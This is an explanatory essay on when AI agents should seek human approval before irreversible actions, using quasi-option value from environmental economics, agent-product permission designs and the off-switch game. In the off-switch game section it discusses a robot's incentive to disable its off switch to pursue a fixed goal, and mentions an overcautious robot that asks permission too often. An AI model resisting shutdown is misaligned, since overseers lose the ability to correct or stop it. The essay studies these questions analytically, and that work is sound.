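# Irreversible actions and prior human approval: what waiting for information is worth

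## Approval before an action and correction after it

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through software or a machine rather than only producing text for a person to read. Agents edit files, answer customers, buy goods and steer robots, and they sometimes make mistakes. People can review an action before the agent carries it out and refuse it if it is wrong, or they can let the agent go ahead and correct any mistakes afterwards. Environmental economists showed in 1974 that an irreversible action should meet a stricter test than a reversible one, provided that waiting brings information. This condition is easy to overlook, and it matters a great deal for AI agents.

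### One agent with four jobs

Suppose a small warehouse firm uses an agent in its office and on its floor. One morning the agent has four jobs: delete customer records more than seven years old, pay a supplier's invoice, post a reply to a complaint on a public review site, and move a heavy crate out of an aisle with a robotic forklift. Each job takes one or more tool calls, which are operations that an agent asks other software to carry out, such as deleting a file or sending a message. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how customers use the AI company's Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system that has tools of this kind. The firm is the agent's principal, the person or organisation for whom it acts.

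All four jobs look routine, but each can go wrong in a way the agent cannot see. One of the old records may belong to a customer who is suing the firm. The invoice may list a fraudster's account number. The reply may reveal the complainant's home address. Somebody may be standing behind the crate.

Under prior approval, a person gives permission before the agent acts. The office manager would check the list of records, the account number, the draft reply and the picture from the forklift's camera, and approve or reject each action. Under later correction, the agent acts at once, and someone who notices a mistake afterwards undoes it or makes up for it. The manager restores the record from a backup, asks the bank to recover the money, or takes the reply down and apologises. The forklift can fetch a crate back from the wrong shelf, but moving the crate does not undo the injury if it has crushed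 somebody's foot.

Prior approval takes the manager's attention and causes some delay on every action she reviews, including the ones that were fine. Later correction requires only checking if the agent was right, but if the agent was wrong, the firm also bears the reversal cost, which includes everything it takes to restore the earlier state and any harm done in the meantime. An irreversible action is one whose reversal cost is prohibitive, even if someone could undo it in principle.

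The reversal window is the time during which someone can still undo an action. If the firm keeps its backups for thirty days, the window for a deleted record is thirty days. The window for the public reply may close as soon as a stranger has read the address. The window for the payment depends on the bank and on how quickly the recipient moves the money elsewhere. There is almost no window for a crate that is already tipping.

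### Degrees of reversibility

Researchers on automated planning began with a yes-or-no definition: an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions leads back to the starting state. *POLAR* (2026), which proposes a safety check for agents' tool calls, traces how later work turned this into a matter of degree. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts an agent's actions into four classes. Reading a file leaves nothing to undo. Setting a flag in a database has an exact inverse. Booking a ticket has no exact inverse, but the agent can cancel for a fee and leave its user in an acceptable position, so the paper calls such actions compensable. The fourth class is irreversible actions, for which no compensation exists or its cost is prohibitive, such as settling a financial transaction or deleting unique data without a backup.

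Zhai and colleagues derive a useful result almost directly from these definitions. Once an agent has taken a compensable step that conflicts with what its user now wants, someone has to bear the burden of compensating for it. If the conflicting step was irreversible, the user cannot have everything they asked for. A model that plans better does not change this, but designers can, by giving the agent tools with a way to undo their effects or by arranging the work so that irreversible steps come last.

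The classes sort commands, but the harm lies in a command's consequences, so the boundaries between classes are less clear than they look. The scheme treats deletion as the inverse of creating a file, but also, where there is no backup, as a standard case of an irreversible action. Sources disagree even more about email. Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable, since the agent can send a correction, while Anthropic gives an email to a customer as its example of an irreversible action. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), also lists sending communications and making payments as irreversible, alongside permanent deletion. Each classification is right about some emails, since a second message can correct a wrong meeting time but does nothing for a customer whose medical details went to the wrong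 address.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives a more precise test, with three requirements for restoring the earlier state exactly. Someone must have recorded that state in full. Whoever is to restore it must already have the authority to do so without another person's help. And outsiders must not have seen, received or acted on the changed state. The warehouse's deleted record can meet all three requirements if there is a good backup. The payment fails on authority, because the firm cannot withdraw the money from the supplier's account. The public reply fails once an outsider reads it, even if the firm has a perfect copy of the earlier page.

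Restoring a file can also do damage. If a colleague has added notes since the agent changed the file, putting the old version back deletes those notes. The file then looks exactly as it did before the agent changed it, so people may not notice the loss.

People who apply such tests do not always agree. Waghmare and Sufi drafted reversibility labels for 536 tools, and Sufi then reviewed a sample of them. Of 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft and 67 put the tool in a more severe class. The review was not independent, because Sufi is a coauthor and approved most of the ratings in batches after an AI system had proposed them. Sources of disagreement included whether to assume that outsiders had observed the change and who could carry out the recovery.

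### Who pays, and who notices

The principal may see only a small part of the whole reversal cost. If the warehouse deletes a former customer's record, the firm may lose nothing, while the customer loses the proof she needed for an insurance claim. If the reply discloses an address, the firm is embarrassed, but the complainant may have to worry about unwanted visitors. A firm that considers only whether it could live with the result will classify both actions as easy to undo. Prior approval alone does not solve this problem, because the manager who gives it also works for the firm.

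*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends describing an undo in terms of the consequences it reverses, since reverting a file on one's own computer does not retract a release that others have already downloaded. It also recommends giving outsiders a way to contest what an agent did, and time to use it. For example, a customer should be able to get a record corrected without access to the console from which an employee runs the agent.

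A reversal window helps only if somebody notices the mistake before the window closes. The warehouse's thirty days of backups won't help recover a record if nobody looks for it until next spring. The firm will probably hear about a misdirected payment because the legitimate supplier will complain about not receiving the money, but the complaint may come only after the fraudster has emptied the account.

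The IMDA framework includes a case study of Dayos, a Singapore-based seller of business software. Dayos scored each type of request to its IT department by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether human review was feasible. Its AI agent handles 60 percent of the requests, including password resets and access requests, without an engineer. The agent proposes a solution, the employee who made the request confirms or objects, and a reviewer audits a selection of the decisions biweekly. Another 30 percent of requests need an engineer's approval before anything happens. The agent does not handle the remaining 10 percent, which includes security changes.

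Dayos reasons that errors in the automated group do no lasting damage because every action in it is reversible. This is convincing for password resets that reach the right person, but less so for granting access, which can still do lasting damage even though it is easy to undo in the software. An employee who receives too much access has little reason to object, the audit may come days later and may not include that decision, and withdrawing the access does not take back what the employee has read.

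### Three conditions

The economists' argument for being stricter with irreversible actions requires three conditions: the person deciding is uncertain about the result, the action is costly to undo, and information that bears on the result will arrive before the deadline for acting. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) describes business investment in much the same terms. A firm largely cannot recover the money it spends, but it can often wait to learn more about prices, costs and markets before investing. Economists call the value of being able to use that later information, given that one has postponed the irreversible step, quasi-option value. The warehouse's agent faces the same choice on a smaller scale with each of its four jobs.

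Waiting for approval is useful only if there is uncertainty to resolve. Suppose the invoice matches an order, the goods have arrived, and the firm has checked the account number and paid into it many times. The manager's approval is then a formality, and asking for it only delays the payment. Asking is also unnecessary when she is certain that an action is wrong, because she can forbid it once instead of answering each time it comes up.

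Waiting has very little benefit when an action is easy to undo. The agent could move the old records into an archive where any employee can retrieve them for a year. A mistake would then take a few minutes to fix, as long as someone finds it within the year. Archiving the records and seeing who complains may be the quickest way to learn which ones people still need.

A lack of information is harder to spot than either of these, since stopping to ask feels prudent whether or not the answer is worth anything. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis for the environment, says that if ignorance "cannot be resolved then there is nothing to be gained by delay." If the agent asks the manager whether to delete a record and shows her only its number, she can only guess, and waiting until tomorrow would not help. A list of open court cases from the firm's lawyer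 would. In the other cases, the useful information might come from a telephone call to the supplier about the account number, or from a second camera behind the crate. The approver need not already have the information, but somebody has to get it to her in time. If the supplier will not answer until Thursday, the call is no help with an invoice due on Wednesday, unless paying late costs less than paying the wrong person.

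Even when no information is coming, the manager may be right to rule out a doubtful irreversible action because the possible harm outweighs the benefit. But she cannot claim that pausing for approval improved the decision.

### How agent products ask for permission

IMDA distinguishes four levels of human involvement. At the strictest level, a person reviews and approves every action. At the second, the agent needs approval at significant steps, such as writing to a database or making a payment, and the person can step in at any time. At the third, the agent asks for approval only at critical steps or failures, such as before deleting a database or paying more than a set amount. At the loosest level, the agent doesn't ask for approval, and people may audit its actions later.

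Commercial products mix these levels. OpenAI designed Operator, its web-browsing agent, to ask the user for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences. On sensitive sites such as email, it required the user to watch while it worked, and it declined some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents lets developers request a simple confirmation or hand control back so that a person can change an action's details or add context before it runs. LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building agents, lets a person approve, edit or reject a tool call, according to rules the developer sets for each tool. Typically, the agent pauses, shows a person what it is about to do, and resumes only after an explicit decision that the system records.

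The option to edit makes the manager's review more useful. If she can only answer yes or no, she can stop the payment to the wrong account. If she can edit, she can also put in the right account number.

Products also differ in how long a permission lasts. In February 2026, Anthropic described its programming agent, Claude Code, as requiring the user to approve each action by default. CodeBuddy, a similar product from China's Tencent, reads files without approval. According to the IMDA case study, approval to edit files lasts for one session, while approval of a system command can hold permanently for a project. Permanent permission rests on the assumption that later commands will be like the approved one, so CodeBuddy prompts the user again when a command looks suspicious, even if it fits a pattern the user already allowed.

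Every extra question takes some of the user's attention, and several AI companies have warned of approval fatigue, in which people scrutinize actions less as they are asked to approve more of them. Microsoft has argued for sending people only the actions with higher impact or greater uncertainty. When Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls from its customers' agents, only 0.8 percent (roughly 8,000) appeared irreversible, while 73 percent appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. On those figures, most human involvement was in reversible actions.

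The 0.8 percent is a rough guide at best. It comes from one provider, nearly half the calls were for software engineering, and the company could not inspect the underlying data by hand. Claude also classified each call in isolation, so the count can miss a series of small, reversible steps whose combined result is irreversible. The figure also depends on the definition of irreversible, and the classifications above differ on whether a routine email qualifies.

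A product also needs a rule for when nobody answers. IMDA recommends denying the agent's action by default when human supervisors are unreachable. This is clearly right for the warehouse's old records, which can stay on the server for another week, but delaying the invoice might incur a late fee. If the crate is blocking a fire exit, leaving it there is also dangerous, so the agent's designers have to decide beforehand which risk to accept.

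## A dam on a wild river: what waiting for information is worth

Hells Canyon is a deep gorge on the Snake River, on the border between Idaho and Oregon. In the 1950s and 1960s, power companies, federal agencies and conservationists argued over how many dams to build there. Economists who worked on the dispute realized that their usual way of comparing costs and benefits left out the value of delaying an irreversible action.

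John Krutilla, an economist at the research institute Resources for the Future, analysed the canyon twice. First, in a 1958 book, he and Otto Eckstein compared the Army engineers' plan for one massive dam with the Idaho Power company's plan for three smaller ones. They counted electricity, flood control and navigation, and found that a hypothetical two-dam project would be more efficient than either plan. Banzhaf, in a history of Krutilla's work, places the book at the frontier of cost-benefit analysis for its time. But Krutilla and Eckstein treated the beauty of wild country as separate from economic efficiency, so they did not include the loss of the canyon in the costs of any plan.

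After Idaho Power built its three dams, the dispute moved downstream to a site called High Mountain Sheep. According to the appeals court's opinion in *Washington Public Power Supply System v. Federal Power Commission*, a joint venture of private power companies applied for a licence to build there in March 1958, and a rival applied for a nearby site two years later. In November 1960, the Secretary of the Interior wrote to the Federal Power Commission, which licensed dams, and asked it to put off the decision. His letter appears in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Udall v. Federal Power Commission* (1967). A treaty with Canada would supply enough power for some years, he wrote, and his department needed the time to find out whether salmon and steelhead trout could get past the proposed dams on their way to spawn. This was a better argument than a general plea for caution because he explained why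 delay would do little harm and named the research that would make it useful.

The department asked for another postponement in March 1961, but in June 1962 Stewart Udall, who had become Secretary the year before, urged the Commission to recommend that Congress consider having the federal government build the dam. The Commission sided with the private companies in February 1964. In June 1967 the U.S. Supreme Court sent the case back because the Commission had not properly explored whether the federal government should build the dam, or whether anyone should. The Court did not answer either question. Bailey (2017) describes the ruling as a temporary halt, since the Commission could still have granted a licence. In 1975 Congress made the canyon a national recreation area and barred new dams there.

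Building a dam is irreversible even though the dam can be removed, because the land changes while it stands. Fisher and Krutilla (1983) describe these changes in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*. Sediment settles in the still water behind the dam. The banks soak up water and slide into the reservoir when its level drops, as they did at Brownlee Reservoir, farther up the canyon. Removing the dam would expose a different landscape, where different plants and animals would settle. The reversal cost includes all of this, and no amount of money would restore the old canyon within a human lifetime.

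Krutilla had described this asymmetry in a 1967 article, "Conservation Reconsidered". People who preserve a canyon can still dam it later, but they can't reverse the choice once they dam it. *The Economics of Environmental Preservation* (Fisher, Krutilla and Cicchetti, 1972) works out what this implies when the values of power and wilderness change over time. Planners who expect to want less development later should develop less now, because they won't be able to undo it. This conclusion holds even without uncertainty, unlike the 1974 argument, which is the one that bears on asking for approval.

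### A model with two periods

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published the argument in 1974, as did Claude Henry, and Michael Hanemann later restated it. Traeger's *What's the Option?* (2013) gives a simple two-period version. In the first period, someone decides whether to preserve the canyon (x₁ = 0) or build the dam (x₁ = 1). If she preserves it, she chooses again in the second period (x₂). If she builds, the dam stays, so if x₁ = 1, then x₂ = 1. The benefits are u₁(x₁) in the first period and u₂(x₁, x₂, θ) in the second, where θ stands for whatever she does not know yet, such as how much the wild river will turn out to be worth.

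Suppose a dam would yield 60 in each of two periods. The wild river yields 30 in the first period and, in the second, either 150 (with probability 0.4) or 10 (with probability 0.6). These figures are invented and already in present values. Building now is worth 120. The river's average value in the second period is 0.4 × 150 + 0.6 × 10 = 66, so preserving it for ever is worth 96. A standard cost-benefit analysis subtracts the value of preserving from the value of building, which gives a net present value (NPV) of 24 in favour of building.

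The decision maker can leave the river alone this year and still build the dam next year, but this comparison leaves out that option. Traeger therefore gives three values for preserving the river in the first period, depending on what the decision maker can do afterwards. In the table, E is the probability-weighted average over the possible values of θ, and "max" means that she picks the better of building and preserving in the second period.

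| Plan | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | V(1) = u₁(1) + E[u₂(1, 1, θ)] | 60 + 60 = 120 |
| Preserve for ever | Vⁿ(0) = u₁(0) + E[u₂(0, 0, θ)] | 30 + 66 = 96 |
| Preserve now, choose again later without any news | Vᵖ(0) = u₁(0) + max E[u₂(0, x₂, θ)] | 30 + 66 = 96 |
| Preserve now, learn θ, then choose | Vˡ(0) = u₁(0) + E[max u₂(0, x₂, θ)] | 30 + 0.4 × 150 + 0.6 × 60 = 126 |

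If no news arrives, she has to pick one plan for the second period and accept its average result, 66 for keeping the river or 60 for building the dam. If she learns θ first, she can keep the river when it is worth 150 and build the dam when the river is worth only 10, for an average of 96. Her average when she learns θ can never be lower than her best average without it, because she can always ignore θ and choose as she would have anyway. It is higher whenever some possible news would change her choice. This is a case of Jensen's inequality.

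Quasi-option value (QOV) is the gain from learning, given that she has postponed the dam. It equals Vˡ(0) − Vᵖ(0), or 30. Simple option value (SOV) is the gain from being free to build later if she learns nothing in the meantime. It equals Vᵖ(0) − Vⁿ(0), which is zero here because without news she would still prefer the river to the dam in the second period. Waiting and learning is worth 126 and building now is worth 120, so waiting is better by 6. If there is nothing to learn, building now is better by 24.

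The 6 is also the average gain from waiting minus the loss in the first period. The river yields 30 in that period and the dam would have yielded 60, so the decision maker loses 30 by waiting. In return, she avoids being stuck with a dam if the river turns out to be worth 150. That leaves her 90 better off with a probability of 0.4, or 36 on average. If the river turns out to be worth 10, she builds the dam one period late and loses only the 30.

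The figure of 10 doesn't affect the choice between building and waiting. The river could be worth nothing in the bad case, or 50, and waiting would still be better by exactly 6, because she would build in the second period either way. Waiting is worthwhile only if the news might stop the dam. The same is true of prior approval for an AI agent. When the manager of the warehouse firm approves an action that the agent would have taken anyway, the delay gains the firm nothing. All the benefit of asking comes from the actions that she refuses or changes.

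In this example, building now is better if the study of the river costs more than 6. If the biologists have a probability q of finding the answer and otherwise learn nothing, waiting is worth 96 + 30q, which is more than 120 only if q is above 0.8. At q = 0.75, it would be better to build the dam, even though the river might be worth more than twice as much and its loss would be permanent.

### When to act now

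Traeger's rule follows from these definitions. Acting now is strictly better only if

NPV > QOV + SOV.

In the example, 24 is less than 30, so the decision maker should wait. The conventional test requires only that NPV be positive. The new test is stricter, but only if postponing the action has some value.

An irreversible action can still be worth taking. Suppose the river would be worth 130 in the good case instead of 150. Quasi-option value is then 28 and simple option value is 2, but NPV rises to 32, so the dam should go ahead. Economists have sometimes confused the value of learning with the case for waiting. Myrick Freeman argued in 1984 that quasi-option value could be negative. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, replied that he had calculated the net benefit of preservation, which can be negative, and mislabeled it. They also pointed out that Arrow and Fisher had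 never claimed an irreversible action must be wrong. Irreversibility reduces the benefits of acting, and one then weighs them against the costs as usual.

Simple option value is zero in the dam example, but it is often larger than quasi-option value. Traeger gives the case of an investment that costs 1 and returns either 4 or nothing, with equal probability, so investing now has an NPV of 1. If a delay of one period reduces the present value of both the cost and the return by a tenth, investing later without learning anything is worth 0.9, which is the simple option value. An investor who learns the result first invests only if the return will be 4, and has an expected gain of 1.35. Quasi-option value is the difference, 0.45. If she compared the NPV of 1 with the 0.45 alone, she would mistakenly invest immediately, even though waiting is worth 1.35.

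Many of an AI agent's jobs look more like this investment than like the dam. For the warehouse firm, deleting old customer records tomorrow is worth almost as much as deleting them today. Simple option value is therefore nearly as large as NPV, and the information only has to be worth more than the small difference between them to justify waiting. Even a slight chance that the lawyer's list of open court cases would save a record is reason enough to wait for the list, if reading it takes little time. Paying an invoice is similar until it falls due. When delay would lose much of an action's value, the information must be worth much more to justify waiting. The rule needs another term when waiting does irreversible harm of its own, as when an agent's machine is about to hit something.

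Whether to delay an action depends on how much the principal would lose by acting later and how likely it is that someone will learn something in the meantime that would change the decision.

### The other option value

The literature on business investment uses almost the same name for a different quantity. In their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck compared the right to invest in a project to a financial option, which gives its owner the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a set price. Their option value is the value of the best plan for someone who can wait and learn, minus the value of the best plan for someone who must choose now or never. In the dam example, these plans are worth 126 and 120, so the Dixit-Pindyck option value is 6.

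Quasi-option value was 30. It measures how much she gains from learning once she has postponed the dam, while the Dixit-Pindyck value measures how much better off she is overall for having been able to wait. If building now is best even though she could wait, the Dixit-Pindyck value is zero, because she won't use the option. Quasi-option value can still be positive, as it was when the river's higher value was 130.

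Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, claimed that the two were formally equivalent. He subtracted the value of the best plan without learning from the value of the best plan with it, and cancelled the terms that appeared in both, which left the formula for quasi-option value. But the cancellation works only if postponing is the best plan in both cases. In the dam example, it is best to wait with learning but to build without it, so Fisher's cancellation would give 30, while the actual difference is 6.

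Mensink and Requate (2005), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, corrected the claim. They split the Dixit-Pindyck value into quasi-option value and the value of postponement itself, apart from any new information. In the example, postponing without learning is worth 96 and building now is worth 120, so postponement itself is worth −24. Adding this to the quasi-option value of 30 gives the Dixit-Pindyck value of 6.

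Some of the confusion remains. The OECD chapter defines quasi-option value as the expected value of waiting minus the value of either immediate development or permanent preservation, whichever is larger. In the dam example that gives 6, which is the Dixit-Pindyck value under the other name. Both methods lead to the same decision if people apply them correctly. But someone who compares the 6, which already accounts for the benefits of building, with the NPV of 24 is subtracting NPV twice and would wrongly build the dam.

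Traeger considers the Dixit-Pindyck value the simpler guide to a decision, because the rule is to postpone whenever it is positive. He thinks the other two values explain more, because they show the gain from learning and the loss from waiting separately. Seeing the two separately helps someone designing approvals for an AI agent decide whether to find a better-informed reviewer or a faster one, which they could not decide from a single figure.

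### When better information justifies less caution

In the dam example, the prospect of better information favours preservation, but this is not true of every decision. Larry Epstein showed in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (1980) that when people choose how much to do, and not only whether to do it, the prospect of better information can lead them to commit either more or less now, depending on how the benefits vary with the amount.

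A ship has three days of spare fuel and two ports ahead, one of which is closed. If the captain won't find out which one until she arrives, she has to keep two days of fuel so she can try both. If she expects a radio message to tell her in time, one day of fuel is enough, and she can burn the other two now to go faster. She can't get that fuel back, but expecting information makes it sensible to burn more.

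The result for the dam holds because the choice is all or nothing and building leaves no later choice to make. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some of the conclusions need modifying when development can take any level between none and full. Fisher and Krutilla show that the result still holds for a large area divisible into separate tracts, as long as the benefits of developing one tract do not depend on what happens to the others. They admit that this is their least plausible assumption.

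The original result fits well with actions such as deleting a particular record or sending a particular payment, because they are close to all or nothing. But an agent can be allowed to spend more or less of its budget this week, and the prospect of a better forecast next week could justify either a higher or a lower limit.

### When only acting brings information

So far, we have assumed that the biologists can study the river without building anything. In 1984, Jon Miller and Frank Lad considered cases in which developing is the only way to learn about its effects. Freeman made the same point independently. If nobody learns anything by waiting, waiting has no quasi-option value, and the chance to learn becomes a reason to develop.

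In their reply to Freeman, Fisher and Hanemann accepted the logic but doubted that it applied to most disputes over nature. They agreed that it fits oil exploration off the California coast, where a company may have to drill a well to learn whether there is enough oil to sell. But the main uncertainty in a preservation dispute is usually the value of what development would destroy. If a forest plant might contain a useful medicine, researchers find out by studying the plant, which they can't do once the forest is gone.

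They also asked how much development it takes to learn something. Freeman had assumed that any development, however little, would reveal the whole answer. In that case, the best plan may be a very small trial. Suppose the numbers in the dam example describe a forest instead, benefits are proportional to area, and the only way to learn the forest's value is to clear a tenth of it. The trial yields 33 in the first period. Afterwards, the owner either keeps the remaining nine tenths, for a total of 141, or clears everything, for 60. With the same probabilities, the plan is worth 33 + 0.4 × 141 + 0.6 × 60 = 125.4. That is better than clearing the whole forest at once, which is worth 120, and almost as good as learning the forest's value without clearing any of it.

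AI agents can often take a small first step like this. Before the warehouse's agent pays a large invoice into a new account, it could send a small sum and have an employee call the supplier, on a number the firm already had, to ask whether the money arrived. A trial can also show whether an action is reversible at all. Fisher and Krutilla cite a 1976 result by Kip Viscusi and Richard Zeckhauser that some development may be worthwhile just to find out whether it can be undone. Similarly, the warehouse's agent could delete a copy of one record and try to restore it from the backup before relying on the backup for thousands of records.

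A trial is useful only if its results appear in time. Fisher and Krutilla give the example of the chlorofluorocarbons once common in refrigerators. The gases mostly escape after people scrap the equipment, then damage the ozone layer, which later leads to skin cancers. By the time a trial of these gases produced results, it would be too late to prevent much of the harm. An agent's mistakes can also be slow to appear. If the agent deletes fifty records and nobody complains for a month, the firm has learned very little about whether it will need one of them in a lawsuit next year.

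In recent models of AI adoption, the decision also depends on where information comes from. Joshua Gans argues in *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) that learning about AI's harms mainly by seeing people use it generally favours faster adoption, especially if regulators can reverse it. If regulators could learn as much from research beforehand, the argument for delay would be stronger.

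Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, considers a firm that can install an AI system now, run a limited pilot, or wait. A firm that waits learns for free how good AI has become, but it learns how to use AI in its own business only by trying. A pilot is better than waiting if it raises the expected value of the later decision by more than it costs. One illustrative calculation assumes that the installed system would capture only a fifth of later improvements in AI. The pilot is then worth 0.117, waiting 0.014 and immediate installation −0.098. If the system would capture four fifths of the improvements, immediate installation is worth 0.358 and becomes the best choice.

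These figures come from assumptions Tewari chose to illustrate different possibilities, not from data on firms. Tewari also assumes that a pilot adds a known amount to the firm's skill, so the model leaves out one of the best reasons to run a pilot, which is that it could show the whole idea is bad. Tewari works for an investment firm that specialises in AI and discloses that it may benefit. Still, the distinction between what a firm can learn by waiting and what it can learn only by trying is sound, and it also applies to single actions. A manager can look up an account number before the agent pays, but she may not learn how customers will react to a new style of reply until the agent has posted a few.

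### How large the effect is

The size of quasi-option value is much harder to establish than its existence. In *Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1989) estimated it for a partly hypothetical case based on a wild relative of corn found by researchers in the mountains of Mexico. Unlike ordinary corn, the plant grows back every year, and breeders hoped to pass this trait on to crops. The paper assumed a one in four chance that preserving the plant's habitat would bring any benefit. It estimated the expected future benefits of developing the land at $3.1 billion, about four times the $0.76 billion from preserving it. Quasi-option value still came to $328 million. Immediate development would therefore have been worthwhile only if its first-period benefits exceeded those of preservation by at least that amount. An analyst who ignored learning would have approved development for any first-period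 gain.

Estimates from real decisions are rare. The OECD chapter describes a 2002 study of tropical forest in Costa Rica, in which Bulte and colleagues found that uncertainty about the forest's value justified preserving more of it. But this uncertainty mattered considerably less than more ordinary questions, such as how to count the forest's benefits to the rest of the world and how fast its value will rise as forests become scarcer. An earlier study had similar results, though the OECD considers the evidence too thin to tell whether the pattern is general.

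A survey about Clear Lake in Iowa gave a much larger figure. Corrigan and colleagues (2008) asked people what they would pay to improve the lake's water. People would pay less for an improvement now than if they could put off the decision for a year and learn more first. This difference, which economists call a commitment cost, was more than 75 percent of average willingness to pay. However, the survey had only 158 respondents, the payments were hypothetical, and some people may have preferred to delay for reasons unrelated to learning.

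The two results are less contradictory than they look, because Bulte and colleagues estimated how much forest a country should keep, while Corrigan and colleagues measured how much ordinary people dislike deciding before they know enough. People may value the chance to learn far more than its benefit to their decisions justifies, which is a reason to be careful with approval rules that rest on how reassuring it feels to be asked. The Costa Rican result also suggests that a firm should find out what a mistake would cost, including the costs to people outside the firm, before it tries to estimate the value of waiting for each of an agent's actions.

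## The off-switch game: when a reviewer's answer is worth waiting for

In the dam example, biologists supplied the information. When an AI agent stops to ask for approval, the information is a person's yes or no, and its value depends on what that person knows and how often they are wrong. The off-switch game is a small model of the agent's choice of whether to ask, although AI safety researchers devised it for a different problem.

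*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether a robot would let people switch it off. A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off. Stuart Russell, a co-author, sums up the worry as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The paper shows that this reason disappears if the robot's goal is to do what a person wants, the robot is unsure what that is, and the person knows.

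### Act, switch off or ask

The robot is considering one action, which is worth U to the person. U may be positive or negative, and the robot knows only how probable each value is. It can act at once, which yields U. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can tell the person what it proposes and wait for her to allow the action or switch it off. In the model, waiting does not reduce the payoff.

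Without asking, the robot should act if the average value of U is positive and switch itself off otherwise, which is worth max(E[U], 0). If it asks a person who knows U exactly, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, which is worth E[max(U, 0)]. The gain from deferring to her is therefore

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever U could turn out either way.

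Suppose that posting the warehouse's reply to a complaint earns the firm $40 with probability 0.9 and costs it $200 with probability 0.1. Posting without asking earns $36 − $20 = $16 on average. If a manager who can tell good replies from bad ones checks first, the average rises to $36, because she prevents an average loss of $20. If a bad reply would cost $500 instead, posting without asking would lose $14 on average, so the agent should not do it. The manager's answer is then worth $36, because without it the agent would have dropped the good replies too.

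The formula has the same form as quasi-option value. In the second period of the dam example, U is the value of building minus the value of keeping the river, which is −90 with probability 0.4 and 50 with probability 0.6. The average is −6, so without news the decision maker keeps the river. With news she builds only when U is 50, for an average gain of 0.6 × 50 = 30, which is the quasi-option value calculated earlier. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their result is exactly analogous to a general theorem that free information cannot make a rational decision maker worse off on average.

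Economists weigh the value of information against what is lost by waiting for it, but the off-switch game leaves out that loss. The robot's action is worth just as much after the person answers as before, so even slightly useful information justifies waiting. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) argues that an AI agent might still not defer, because it might not value learning in the way the theorem assumes or might not be certain of learning what people actually prefer.

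### When the person is sometimes wrong

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a poor reviewer is a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car. Even if the car drives badly, the toddler is unlikely to understand the problem, so it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch.

If the person can make mistakes, let π(U) be the probability that she lets an action worth U go ahead. The gain from deferring becomes E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0), which can be negative. If her answers are unrelated to U, deferring is worth a fraction of E[U], which is never more than the robot could get by choosing the better of acting and stopping without asking.

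For people between these extremes, the paper assumes that the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The gain is then

σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π′(U) is how fast her chance of approving rises as the action gets better, and C is the event that she overrules what the robot would have done on its own. The first term is what the robot gains because her answers track the action's value, and the second is what it would lose if she overruled it at random. Asking helps most when the robot is very unsure and she is a good judge. When the robot is nearly sure, even a moderately unreliable person can do more harm than good.

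Designers cannot solve this by making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants. In the paper's calculations, such a robot has a stronger incentive to ask but produces less value, and the loss is larger when it has more actions to choose from.

*CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, discusses what happens when asking also burdens the person who answers. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a family of models, an AI system learns what a person wants by watching and asking her. The essay's example is a household robot that asks permission before picking up a mug, rinsing a plate or touching a cushion. It would never do anything its owner didn't want, but it would be so annoying that it would be practically useless. Asking once about a whole plan takes less attention, but people judge long plans less reliably than single steps. The warehouse's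 manager probably wouldn't properly review either a request to "clean up the old records" or 5,000 separate deletion requests. A single list with the unusual records at the top would serve her better.

### A rule for approval

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, did away with the normal distribution and with any particular pattern of human error. They found that five numbers settle the robot's choice: the chance that the action is good, its average benefit if it is good, its average harm if it is bad, and the person's chance of deciding correctly in each case. (Their theorem as printed multiplies the harm by her chance of catching a bad action. The proof uses her chance of missing it, which is what the argument needs.)

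Adding a cost of asking to their result gives a simple rule for approval. The rule in this form, and the figures below, are an illustration and not a published finding. Let p be the chance that an action is a mistake, g the gain from a sound action, and L the expected loss from a mistaken one after any correction. The reviewer's catch rate s is the share of mistaken actions that she refuses, and her false refusal rate f is the share of sound actions that she refuses. The cost of delay and attention is c. The agent's three choices are then worth:

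- Act at once: (1 − p)g − pL
- Ask first: (1 − p)(1 − f)g − p(1 − s)L − c
- Drop the action: 0

Subtracting the first line from the second shows that asking beats acting when

p·s·L > (1 − p)·f·g + c.

The left side is the losses the reviewer prevents, and the right side is the value of the sound actions she blocks plus the loss from asking her. If asking is also worth less than zero, the agent should drop the action.

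Suppose one action in a thousand is a mistake (p = 0.1%), a sound action gains $50, and asking costs $2. The reviewer catches 60 percent of mistakes and wrongly refuses 5 percent of sound actions. The table shows the average value per action in two cases, one where a mistake is irreversible and costs $20,000, and one where someone always notices the mistake and undoes it for $200.

| Choice | Irreversible, L = $20,000 | Always noticed and undone, L = $200 |
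|---|---|---|
| Act at once | $29.95 | $49.75 |
| Ask first | $37.45 | $45.37 |
| Drop the action | $0 | $0 |

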